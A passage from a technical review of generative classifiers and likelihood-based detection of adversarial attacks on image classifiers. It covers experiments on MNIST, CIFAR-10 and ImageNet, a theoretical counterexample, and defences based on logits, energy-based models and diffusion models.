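| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on heavily blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on unblurred photographs | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

The researchers trained the models for the new datasets with extra weight on the label, and accuracy stayed near the MNIST level. But on the unblurred version, the model assigned high likelihoods to blends, as on CIFAR-10. So poor classification does not cause the failure. Fetaya and colleagues attribute it to class-unrelated entropy, the variation that remains once the class is known. Most pixels of a handwritten 7 are predictable from the average 7, but the label "cat" does not determine where the cat is in a photograph, how it is posed or what is behind it.

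The label accounts for at most 3.3 bits in either dataset, but the datasets differ in how much else the model has to describe. An MNIST digit takes about 1,100 bits, roughly a tenth of what a CIFAR-10 photograph takes, and an odd change to the strokes is easier to notice when there is so little other variation.

The experiment doesn't fully separate this explanation from the contrast effect. Adding a different photograph behind each digit increases variation unrelated to class, but it also means that blending two images averages their backgrounds, which makes the result smoother. The experiment also tested blends rather than attacks, so it is less direct evidence about why detection fails against an attacker.

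### An attack that never leaves the accepted region

The blends suggest a way to attack the classifier and detector together. Fetaya and colleagues used the boundary attack, but required the image at every step to pass the detector as well as fool the classifier. To attack a photograph of a frog, the search could start from a real photograph of a truck that the system accepts and gradually make it look like the frog while the classifier still mislabels it.

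This attack had an undetected success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on MNIST. Fetaya and colleagues connect both results to the blends. On CIFAR-10, the search can move from one class to another without crossing a region of low likelihood. Such regions separate the digits in MNIST, so an attack that has to be accepted at every step gets stuck. Their basic attack, which did not have to stay in the accepted region while it searched, sometimes succeeded on MNIST.

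The Carlini–Wagner attack was much less effective on the CIFAR-10 models than the boundary attack. If only the Carlini–Wagner attack had been used, the models would have looked about as robust as Li and colleagues' classifiers did on CIFAR-binary. Fetaya and colleagues pointed out this similarity and noted that Li and colleagues had not tried the boundary attack. The boundary attack needs only the system's final decision, so unhelpful gradients do not affect it.

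However, high likelihood between classes can't be the only reason that generative classifiers are easy to fool. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the blending test on their diffusion classifier with 500 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, and it assigned lower likelihood to the blends than to the originals, as it should. But the classifier mislabelled all 216 images that they attacked with PGD at ε = 8/255. They did not test a detector, which might still have flagged the attacked images by their likelihoods.

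### A nearly perfect model with errors everywhere nearby

The CIFAR-10 models were far from perfect, so their results don't settle whether a better model would detect every attack. Fetaya and colleagues' counterexample shows that a model can be close to the true distribution and still miss attacks. The classes in this example overlap slightly, unlike Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres, so a model can make mistakes and still have a tiny KL divergence from the data.

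The inputs are points in 3,072 dimensions, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values. Half belong to class A and half to class B, and they fall into three regions around a common centre:

| Region | Distance from the centre | Share of all inputs | True class | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Below 1 | 0.005% | A (99.99%) | B (99.9995%) |
| Shell | 1 to 1.01 | 49.995% | A | A |
| Outer ring | 2 to 3 | 50% | B | B |

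A point from class A falls in the ball with probability λ₁ = 10⁻⁴, and otherwise in the shell. A point from class B falls in the ball with probability λ₂ = 10⁻⁸, and otherwise in the outer ring. Points are spread evenly within each region. A point in the ball is therefore 10,000 times as likely to belong to A as to B.

The model describes class B perfectly and makes one mistake about class A. It spreads A evenly over the ball and the shell together, as if they were a single larger ball of radius 1.01. That larger ball has

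1.01³⁰⁷² ≈ 1.9 × 10¹³

times the volume of the original one. The model therefore thinks that a point from A falls in the inner ball with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, instead of 10⁻⁴. This is much less than the 10⁻⁸ for class B, so it labels everything in the ball B, with 99.9995% confidence.

This mistake has almost no effect on the model's average likelihood. Only one input in 20,000 comes from class A and falls in the ball. For such a point, the model's density is too low by a factor of 1.9 billion, or 21.4 nats. Averaged over all inputs, this adds about 0.0011 nats, and slightly higher densities in the shell bring the total down to

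KL(data‖model) ≈ 0.0010 nats

On an image benchmark, this would be a difference of about 0.0000005 bits per dimension. The divergence in the other direction, KL(model‖data), is even smaller, about 0.00005 nats. The classifier is 99.995% accurate on clean inputs. If the training set had 50,000 points, like CIFAR-10's, only two or three would be in the ball.

The attacker can move any point in the shell towards the centre by Δ = 0.01, into the ball. If the coordinates were pixel brightnesses, this would dim the image by about 1%. The true class is still almost certainly A, but the model now labels the point B. The shell contains nearly half of all inputs, so the attack works on nearly half of them.

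The attacked point also passes the marginal test, because the model's density in the ball is about 190,000 times its density in the shell, so the point's log density is 12 nats higher than the original's. An upper limit two standard deviations above the mean would not help, since the scores of ordinary points in the shell and the outer ring already differ by more than 3,000 nats.

The logit test also accepts the attacked point, because the point's logit for B is far higher than that of an ordinary point from B. An upper limit on that logit would reject the attacked point here, but only because the outer ring is so large that B's ordinary points have a very low density. If we moved those ordinary points from the ring to a separate ball of radius 1.006, well away from the shell, their density would be about the same as B's density in the first ball, and the attacked point would have an ordinary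 logit for B. The model's KL divergence from the data would not change.

Fetaya and colleagues proved a general version. For any limit on the two KL divergences, any confidence level and any step size, there is a case with enough dimensions where more than a third of inputs are within one step of an error made with that confidence. The density at the error is at least the median density, so a test that rejects low-likelihood inputs can catch it only by also rejecting about half of the clean inputs. They also ruled out two trivial ways to get this result: data so tightly packed that one step crosses all of it, and a distribution so jagged that neighbouring points have unrelated densities.

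The number of dimensions matters because it determines how much more volume the shell has than the inner ball. With the same Δ, λ₁ and λ₂ but 784 dimensions, as in an MNIST digit, the larger ball has only about 2,400 times the volume of the inner one, and the model would label the inner ball correctly. For the attack to work again, the shell would have to be about 0.04 thick, and the attacker would need a step four times as long.

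KL divergence weights each of a model's errors by how often clean data fall where the error occurs. An attacker can choose inputs there every time, even if they are rare in clean data. A small KL divergence from the data therefore can't, by itself, guarantee that a generative classifier will detect every attack. A guarantee would need further assumptions about the data, the model or both. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* makes such assumptions for discriminative Bayesian models and acknowledges that they are strong.

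### Do photographs have this geometry?

The counterexample does not show that photographs are arranged like the ball and the shell. The same kind of failure could occur only if a model's rare errors were very close to a large share of ordinary photographs.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched real datasets for a region that contains a given share of the images but has few other images nearby. If a classifier made all its errors in such a region, most images would be safe from small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, they found a region with 5.14% of the test images. Adding every image within an L2 distance of 0.49 increased this share to only 5.83%. In the counterexample, by contrast, nearly half of the inputs are within 0.01 of a region that contains 0.005% of them.

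For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the best region they found grew from 5.94% of the images to 18.13%. A larger region grew from 14.2% to 29.2%. They compared this with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier, which mislabelled 12.7% of clean images and 53.0% of attacked ones. The arrangement of the images therefore doesn't seem to force classifiers to be as vulnerable as they are. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that a later, more accurate estimate strengthened this conclusion, but argues that such limits also depend on how the labels are distributed.

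These measurements don't rule out a generative classifier that detects attacks on photographs, but they don't show that training would produce one. Mahloujifar and colleagues looked for the safest place for a classifier's errors, and noted that it might be infeasible to learn a classifier with its errors there. A model trained for likelihood could have its errors somewhere much less safe, and its benchmark score would be almost the same. Fetaya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models can't answer the question either, because a model that mislabels 16% of clean photographs doesn't show what a nearly perfect one would do.

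## Do other statistics or newer generative models do better?

Several other statistics detect ordinary attacks on photographs far better than pixel likelihood does, but researchers have tested only some of them against attackers who know about the detector, and those attackers usually evade detection more often. Diffusion models have made generative classifiers much harder to fool, but they take a lot of computing. These classifiers are built for robust classification, which means labelling attacked images correctly instead of rejecting them. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers under attack, still rely on adversarial training.

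### How logits react to added noise

An ordinary classifier has no estimate of p(x), but a defender can test how stable its logits are. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, added random noise to an image and measured how the gaps between its logits changed. If y is the predicted label and z is any other class, their statistic is

g(y, z) = (logit of z − logit of y, with noise) − (logit of z − logit of y, without noise)

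averaged over many noisy copies of the image. Noise makes a classifier slightly less certain, so g tends to be a little above zero for a clean photograph. On an attacked photograph, noise also undoes part of the attack, so g rises much more for the class the image originally belonged to.

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others. Roth and colleagues therefore standardised g for each pair, using its mean and standard deviation on training images, and gave each pair its own threshold. The test rejects an image if any class's standardised g exceeds its threshold.

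Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that the logit for "dog" is 5 higher than the logit for "cat". Adding noise shrinks this lead to 2 on average, so the drop, g, is 3. If g for this pair averages 0.2 on clean photographs of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the attacked image is 5.6 standard deviations above that average. The test can reject the image even though the classifier still labels it "dog".

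Measurements on CIFAR-10 support this explanation. With ε = 8/255, an attacked image was about 13 times as close to its original as to any other image in the dataset. Noise raised the probability of the original class faster than that of any other class, though not enough to restore the correct label. The attacked images were also slightly farther from the nearest decision boundary than clean ones (an average L2 distance of 0.37 versus 0.27). The test was therefore detecting more than undecided outputs, which were all the KL test detected in Carlini–Wagner attacks on digits.

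The table shows results for three networks on CIFAR-10. The detector-aware attacker averages over 100 noisy copies at each PGD step to find a perturbation that still works when the defender adds noise.

| Network | Attacker | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Undetected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | Unaware | 0.2% | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| | Aware | 4.5% | 71.4% | 27.8% |
| 7-layer network | Unaware | 0.8% | 95.0% | 4.8% |
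| | Aware | 2.8% | 75.5% | 23.6% |
| 4-layer network | Unaware | 1.4% | 93.8% | 5.3% |
| | Aware | 4.1% | 81.3% | 16.0% |

The test also detected at least 99.6% of PGD attacks on five ImageNet networks at ε = 2/255, but Roth and colleagues ran the detector-aware attack only on CIFAR-10. Even there, an attacker can probably exceed 28%. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that other researchers exposed flaws in the test by running PGD with an objective designed for it.

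### Reading a density into the logits

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* gets an estimate of p(x) from the logits themselves. If f_y(x) is the logit for class y, the method sets p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Summing over the classes and taking the logarithm gives

log p(x) = log Σ exp(f_y(x)) − log Z

The first term is the logsumexp of the logits, and its negative is the energy of the image. Nobody can compute Z, because it is an integral over every possible image.

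A likelihood test does not need the normalizing constant Z, since log Z is the same for every image. Suppose an image has logits of 2, 5 and 1, so its logsumexp is 5.07, and 95% of clean images have a logsumexp above 4. A defender who accepts every image above 4 would accept this one. If log Z were 1,000, the image's log-likelihood would be −994.93 and the threshold would be −996, so the defender would still accept it. The defender would need log Z to calculate bits per dimension or to compare the likelihoods that two models give to one image.

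A model that learns p(x|y) with a separate unknown constant Z for each class cannot apply Bayes' rule, because the constants do not cancel. When trained this way, the paper's network had an accuracy of 30.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.9% when all classes shared one constant.

Ordinary training does not make the logsumexp track density, so JEM (joint energy-based model) adds a second training objective that raises the logsumexp of real images and lowers it for images the model generates. Each training step needs 20 sampling steps, each of which takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Training took about 36 hours on one GPU and regularly diverged, so the researchers had to restart it with different settings.

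They tested JEM's density on unfamiliar datasets. The table gives AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| JEM, likelihood | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, size of the likelihood's gradient | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| JEM, highest class probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, highest class probability | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

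JEM's likelihood ranks SVHN house numbers below the training images more often than not, unlike Glow's. But an ordinary classifier's confidence did better on SVHN and CIFAR-100 without modeling p(x). The gradient score measures how steeply log p(x) changes around the image. The JEM paper argues that an image with high density but steep surroundings is probably outside the typical set. The unknown constant log Z drops out of this score too, because it does not depend on x.

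For attacks, the paper measured robust classification instead of detection. JEM was considerably more robust than an ordinary classifier, but less robust than adversarial training at many perturbation sizes. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) later tested JEM on 512 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255 and found that it labelled only 8.2% of them correctly.

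### A generative classifier fitted to ten numbers

Retraining a large classifier as an energy-based model takes a lot of compute. *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier* (Wang, 2020) instead keeps a trained classifier fixed and fits a small generative model to its logits. A network called SDIM-logit turns the logits into a new representation in which each class has a Gaussian density. The rejection rule is much the same as in the logit test, with a threshold for each class.

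This adds about 12,000 parameters to a classifier with 21 million. With ResNet-18 as the base, training took 40 passes through the data at 20 seconds each, or about 13 minutes on one GPU. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.0%, compared with 95.2% for the original classifier.

Wang set each threshold so that 1% of correctly classified training images would fail, but the test rejected 4.1% of clean test images. With a 2% target, it rejected 6.3%. Some of the extra rejections were images that the classifier got wrong. Still, a false-positive rate set on training images, as Li and colleagues' was, can underestimate the rate on new images.

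At the stricter false-positive setting, SDIM-logit rejected 98.4% of SVHN images, on which pixel likelihoods fail badly. It also rejected more PGD examples as ε rose from 4/255 to 8/255. Wang did not report a detector-aware attack. Because the detector receives only the ten logits, an obvious attack would be to find an image of a frog whose logits look like those of a typical airplane. Standard PGD keeps raising the wrong label's logit because its objective does not favor typical values, so the results against it are little evidence of how the detector would handle an attack that aimed for them.

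### Training detectors on the attacks they will face

Likelihood training barely penalizes a model for assigning high density to regions where clean images rarely fall. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) trained detectors to give low scores in the regions an attacker would look for, in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*.

Each class has its own detector. The cat detector, for example, is trained to give high scores to unaltered photographs of cats. Its negative examples are photographs of everything else, which PGD alters within the ε limit to raise the detector's score as much as possible. At each step, the detector is trained to give the altered images lower scores, and PGD then searches for new ones that still score highly.

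A defender can use the detectors in two ways. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier assigns a label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the input. The generative version has no separate classifier. It assigns the label of the highest-scoring detector and uses that detector's score to accept or reject the input. Yin and colleagues interpreted these scores as log p(x, y) plus an unknown constant, which is also the energy-based interpretation of ordinary logits.

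They tested attacks on the classifier alone, the detectors alone, and both together. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the integrated version detected every attack that targeted only the classifier. The combined attack was the most damaging to it, so the detectors were still vulnerable to an attacker who knew about them. The generative version did better when each version faced the attack that was most effective against it.

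On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Yin and colleagues attacked the first two class detectors directly. The detectors' AUROCs were 0.922 and 0.953 against 20 steps of PGD, and 0.920 and 0.950 against 500 smaller steps. The small drop suggests that the attack used in training was already nearly as strong as PGD can be. This experiment tested only PGD, so it does not prove the performance guarantee that Yin and colleagues claim.

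They also measured how large the average perturbation had to be before every attacked image passed the detector, with the threshold set to accept 95% of clean images. On MNIST the L2 distance was 5.65, compared with 3.68 for the best earlier detector they cite. On CIFAR-10 the gain was smaller, from 1.1 to 1.5. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is still hard to see and gives an L2 distance of 1.74, so attacks on photographs could get past the detector without obvious changes to the image.

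The generative version made about as many errors on attacked CIFAR-10 images as Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier, which mislabelled 53% of them. But targeted attacks on the generative version produced images with more visible features of the wrong class, which suggests that the attacker had to change what the image showed. The main drawback is having to train a detector for every class against its own attacks. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues trained and tested only one detector, for dogs, which had an AUROC of 0.97 at ε = 0.02.

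### A generative classifier for ImageNet

Mackowiak and colleagues scaled up a generative classifier to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used a normalizing flow with a Gaussian for each class and built the flow to resemble ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network. It has about twice as many parameters as ResNet-50 and needs about twice as much computation to label an image. A weight, β, sets how much the label counts in training, as in Ardizzone and colleagues' smaller flow.

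| β | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | AUROC on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (likelihood only) | – | 2.59 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 | 0.66 |
| ∞ (label only) | 76.3% | 47.01 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – | – |

The flow can nearly match ResNet-50's accuracy, but only by losing most of its ability to describe images. With β = 8, it needs more bits per dimension to encode photographs than the 8 a uniform distribution needs. It also becomes worse at detecting corrupted images.

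The last column averages over 15 kinds of corruption, and results vary widely among them. With β = 2, the two-sided likelihood test had an AUROC of 0.95 for both Gaussian noise and reduced contrast, but 0.31 for snow and 0.44 for changes in brightness. A photograph usually scored as more normal after snow was added. This fits the earlier evidence that pixel likelihoods respond mainly to texture.

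Mackowiak and colleagues attacked the flow with a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, which had to change the image about twice as much as it did for ResNet-50. They then added a penalty for detection to the attack, at two weights. The attacker had to make larger changes to fool the classifier and avoid detection, and detection still worked reasonably well in some settings, but it didn't stop the attacks altogether. They measured how much the attacker had to change the image, without a fixed limit on ε, so their results don't give an undetected success rate to compare with those for smaller datasets. They also used only one type of attack, and Fetaya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models had looked fairly robust to Carlini–Wagner until the boundary attack defeated them.

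### How a diffusion model becomes a classifier

A flow has to be invertible, which restricts its design. Diffusion models do not have this restriction, and they learn from a simpler task. Training adds a known amount of Gaussian noise to an image, and a network tries to predict that noise from the noisy image. If the network also receives a label, its errors give a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the image under that label:

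log p(x|y) ≥ C − average of w × ‖predicted noise − actual noise‖²

The average runs over random noise at many strengths, w is a weight for each strength, and C is a small constant. If the network is given the label "cat" and the image shows a cat, it can use what it learned about cats to tell the noise from the fur. Its predictions of the noise should be worse if the label is "truck" instead.

To classify an image, one repeats this for every label and applies the softmax to the negative errors. If the weighted error is 105 for "cat" and 108 for "dog", the classifier assigns "cat" a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or 95%. This assumes that both classes are equally common. If they are not, one adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to its negative error before applying the softmax.

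A loose bound is a problem for likelihood tests, but it doesn't harm classification if the gap is the same size for every class, because the gap then cancels in the softmax.

Zimmermann and colleagues' diffusion classifier computed likelihoods by integration instead of using the denoising bound, and PGD fooled it every time. Chen and colleagues retested that classifier and also measured 0% accuracy under attack. Their own classifier, which uses the bound, did better on the same 512 CIFAR-10 images, as the table shows.

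| Classifier | Clean images | Per-pixel limit of 8/255 | L2 limit of 0.5 | Warping attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained model in the comparison | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| Diffusion classifier with likelihood maximisation | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

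The warping attack shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. The adversarially trained model had learned to resist per-pixel changes of up to 8/255, but it had almost no accuracy under warping. The diffusion classifier had not been trained on any attack, so it was not specialised to one kind of perturbation.

Chen and colleagues also calculated that a perfectly trained diffusion model would label 100% of attacked images correctly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their perfect model minimises its error on a finite set that includes the test images. It therefore compares an attacked photograph with stored copies that include the original, which is nearly always the closest match. A model that labels photographs outside its training set doesn't have this advantage.

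### Raising the likelihood before choosing a label

On attacked images, the trained model's denoising error was much larger than the perfect model's. Chen and colleagues concluded that either the density was inaccurate for these images or the bound was loose. Their full method alters images instead of rejecting them. It changes each pixel value by up to 8/255, in five steps, to reduce the denoising error without using a label, and then classifies the result. Altering the images raised accuracy on attacked images at ε = 8/255 from 35.9% to 75.7%, but lowered it on clean images from 93.6% to 89.9%.

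The idea resembles PixelDefend, which also moved images towards higher likelihood and looked robust until someone attacked the repair step. DiffPure, a later defence, adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Chen and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 71.3% to 44.5% by using exact gradients and a better step size. They found that the repair left enough of the perturbation in place to fool the classifier.

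They attacked their own method in several ways. The main test used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and computed gradients as if the five repair steps left the image unchanged. They could compute the exact gradient only for a version with a single repair step, where attacks using it reduced accuracy to 69.5%, compared with 69.9% for the approximation. Repeated gradient calculations for the same image also gave nearly identical directions, so randomness was not preventing the attacks from finding adversarial examples.

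Another attack looked for images that were already probable, so that the repair step would not change them. It aimed for both a wrong label and a low denoising error, tried three weights for the error, and counted as successful on an image if any weight worked. This is close to a detector-aware attack on a likelihood test. Accuracy was still 77.5%, so the attack did slightly worse than the main one. The same kind of search had completely defeated a likelihood test that used a PixelCNN to protect a separate classifier.

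Chen and colleagues did not reject any images, so there is no detection rate. Under the strongest attack on their full method, 24.3% of images got the wrong label, including those that were wrong before the attack. If a likelihood test were added, this attack's undetected success rate would be at most 24.3%, even if the test detected nothing. At the same ε, Roth and colleagues' aware attacker reached 27.8% against a Wide ResNet. A stronger attack could raise both figures.

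The lead over adversarial training is also small, since 4.8 percentage points on 512 images is a difference of 24 images. Chen and colleagues used so few images because attacking a diffusion classifier takes a lot of computation. A basic version runs the network once for every combination of class and noise strength. With ten classes and 1,000 strengths, that is 10,000 runs to label one image. They modified the last layer to predict the noise for all classes at once, which divides the number of runs by the number of classes. Using fewer noise strengths barely affected accuracy on clean images, but it made the classifier easier to fool.

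A proof can rule out stronger attacks for small perturbations. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how fast a diffusion classifier's output can change as the image changes. A version that classifies images after adding Gaussian noise to them has tighter guarantees. On CIFAR-10, it guarantees the correct label on more than 80% of images for any change with an L2 distance below 0.25, and on more than 70% for changes below 0.5. A distance of 0.5 spread evenly over all the pixel values changes each one by only about 2.3 steps on the 0–255 scale. Changes of 8/255 per value can have an L2 distance more than three times as large, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

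### Using the direction of the noise to detect attacks

A diffusion model also provides the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of a noisy image. The score points in the direction that makes the image more probable. If an attacker has moved a photograph away from where photographs normally lie, the score's magnitude may be unusually large. This magnitude is the same kind of measurement as JEM's gradient score, but a diffusion model can compute it at many noise strengths.

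*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) credits Yoon and colleagues (2021) with showing that the size of the score is a valid measure for detecting adversarial examples. It also reports that the size at a single noise strength depends too much on that strength to fully separate clean images from attacked ones. The expected perturbation score, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead averages the score over many noise strengths.

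The 2025 paper uses these measurements to decide how much noise to add to each image and then remove, not to reject images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the single-strength version raised DiffPure's accuracy on clean images from 89.7% to 92.8%. Accuracy under an attack that accounted for the defence and its randomness went from 48.0% to 47.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. The measurements help tell images apart on average, but using them this way did not make the system harder to fool.

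One can also compare a classifier's output before and after a diffusion model cleans the input. *MDD* (2025) does this for speaker verification, where a system checks whether a recording matches a known voice. Its detector uses the difference

d = |match score of the original − match score of the cleaned recording|

and rejects the recording if d is too large. Cleaning should barely affect an ordinary recording, but should remove the part of an adversarial one that raised its match score. The threshold comes from clean recordings alone, at a chosen false-positive rate, so the defender needs no examples of attacks. But an attacker who can search for a recording with the same wrong score before and after cleaning would make d small.

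*USAD* (2026) describes another current approach, statistical adversarial detection, which compares a set of queries with a set of clean inputs. Most methods use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which maps each input to a list of features and measures the distance between the two sets' average features. As with Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test on batches, rejecting a set does not identify which image was attacked. An attacker who needs only one success could also hide one adversarial image among clean queries.

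### Work on generative classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work measures the likelihood of an image's features instead of its pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) trained a diffusion model on feature vectors that a pretrained encoder computed from images. The model gave high likelihoods to features of familiar images and low likelihoods to those of unfamiliar ones. The paper argues that likelihood works well if the encoder groups images by what they show and the density estimate is accurate.

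Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran a similar experiment on features from a ResNet-18 to find out whether likelihood had failed because it was computed on pixels. They also proved that likelihood is the best possible test if the unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly. Adversarial inputs are not spread uniformly, because an attacker searches for the few that pass. Both papers are about unfamiliar images, so they do not show that feature likelihoods can withstand attacks. Li and colleagues' experiment with VGG16 features suggests that they might not, since changes of only 0.01 per pixel often escaped detection.

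Outside security, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that generative classifiers have significant advantages on realistic benchmarks where test images differ from training images, for example when a background no longer goes with a particular label. But it calls the computation they need for inference, especially with diffusion models, "currently impractically high".

This extra computation is one reason to use diffusion models to help train classifiers instead of running them on every input. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) kept a diffusion model fixed and trained small classifiers on its internal features. These classifiers had meaningful robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without full adversarial training, but they were less accurate than the best adversarially trained networks on both clean and attacked images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion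 Models for Robust Classifier Training* keeps adversarial training and adds images from a diffusion model and an objective that aligns the classifier's features with the diffusion model's. Together, these additions consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The finished classifier runs without the diffusion model, so it is as fast as an ordinary one, but it has no estimate of p(x) with which to reject an image.
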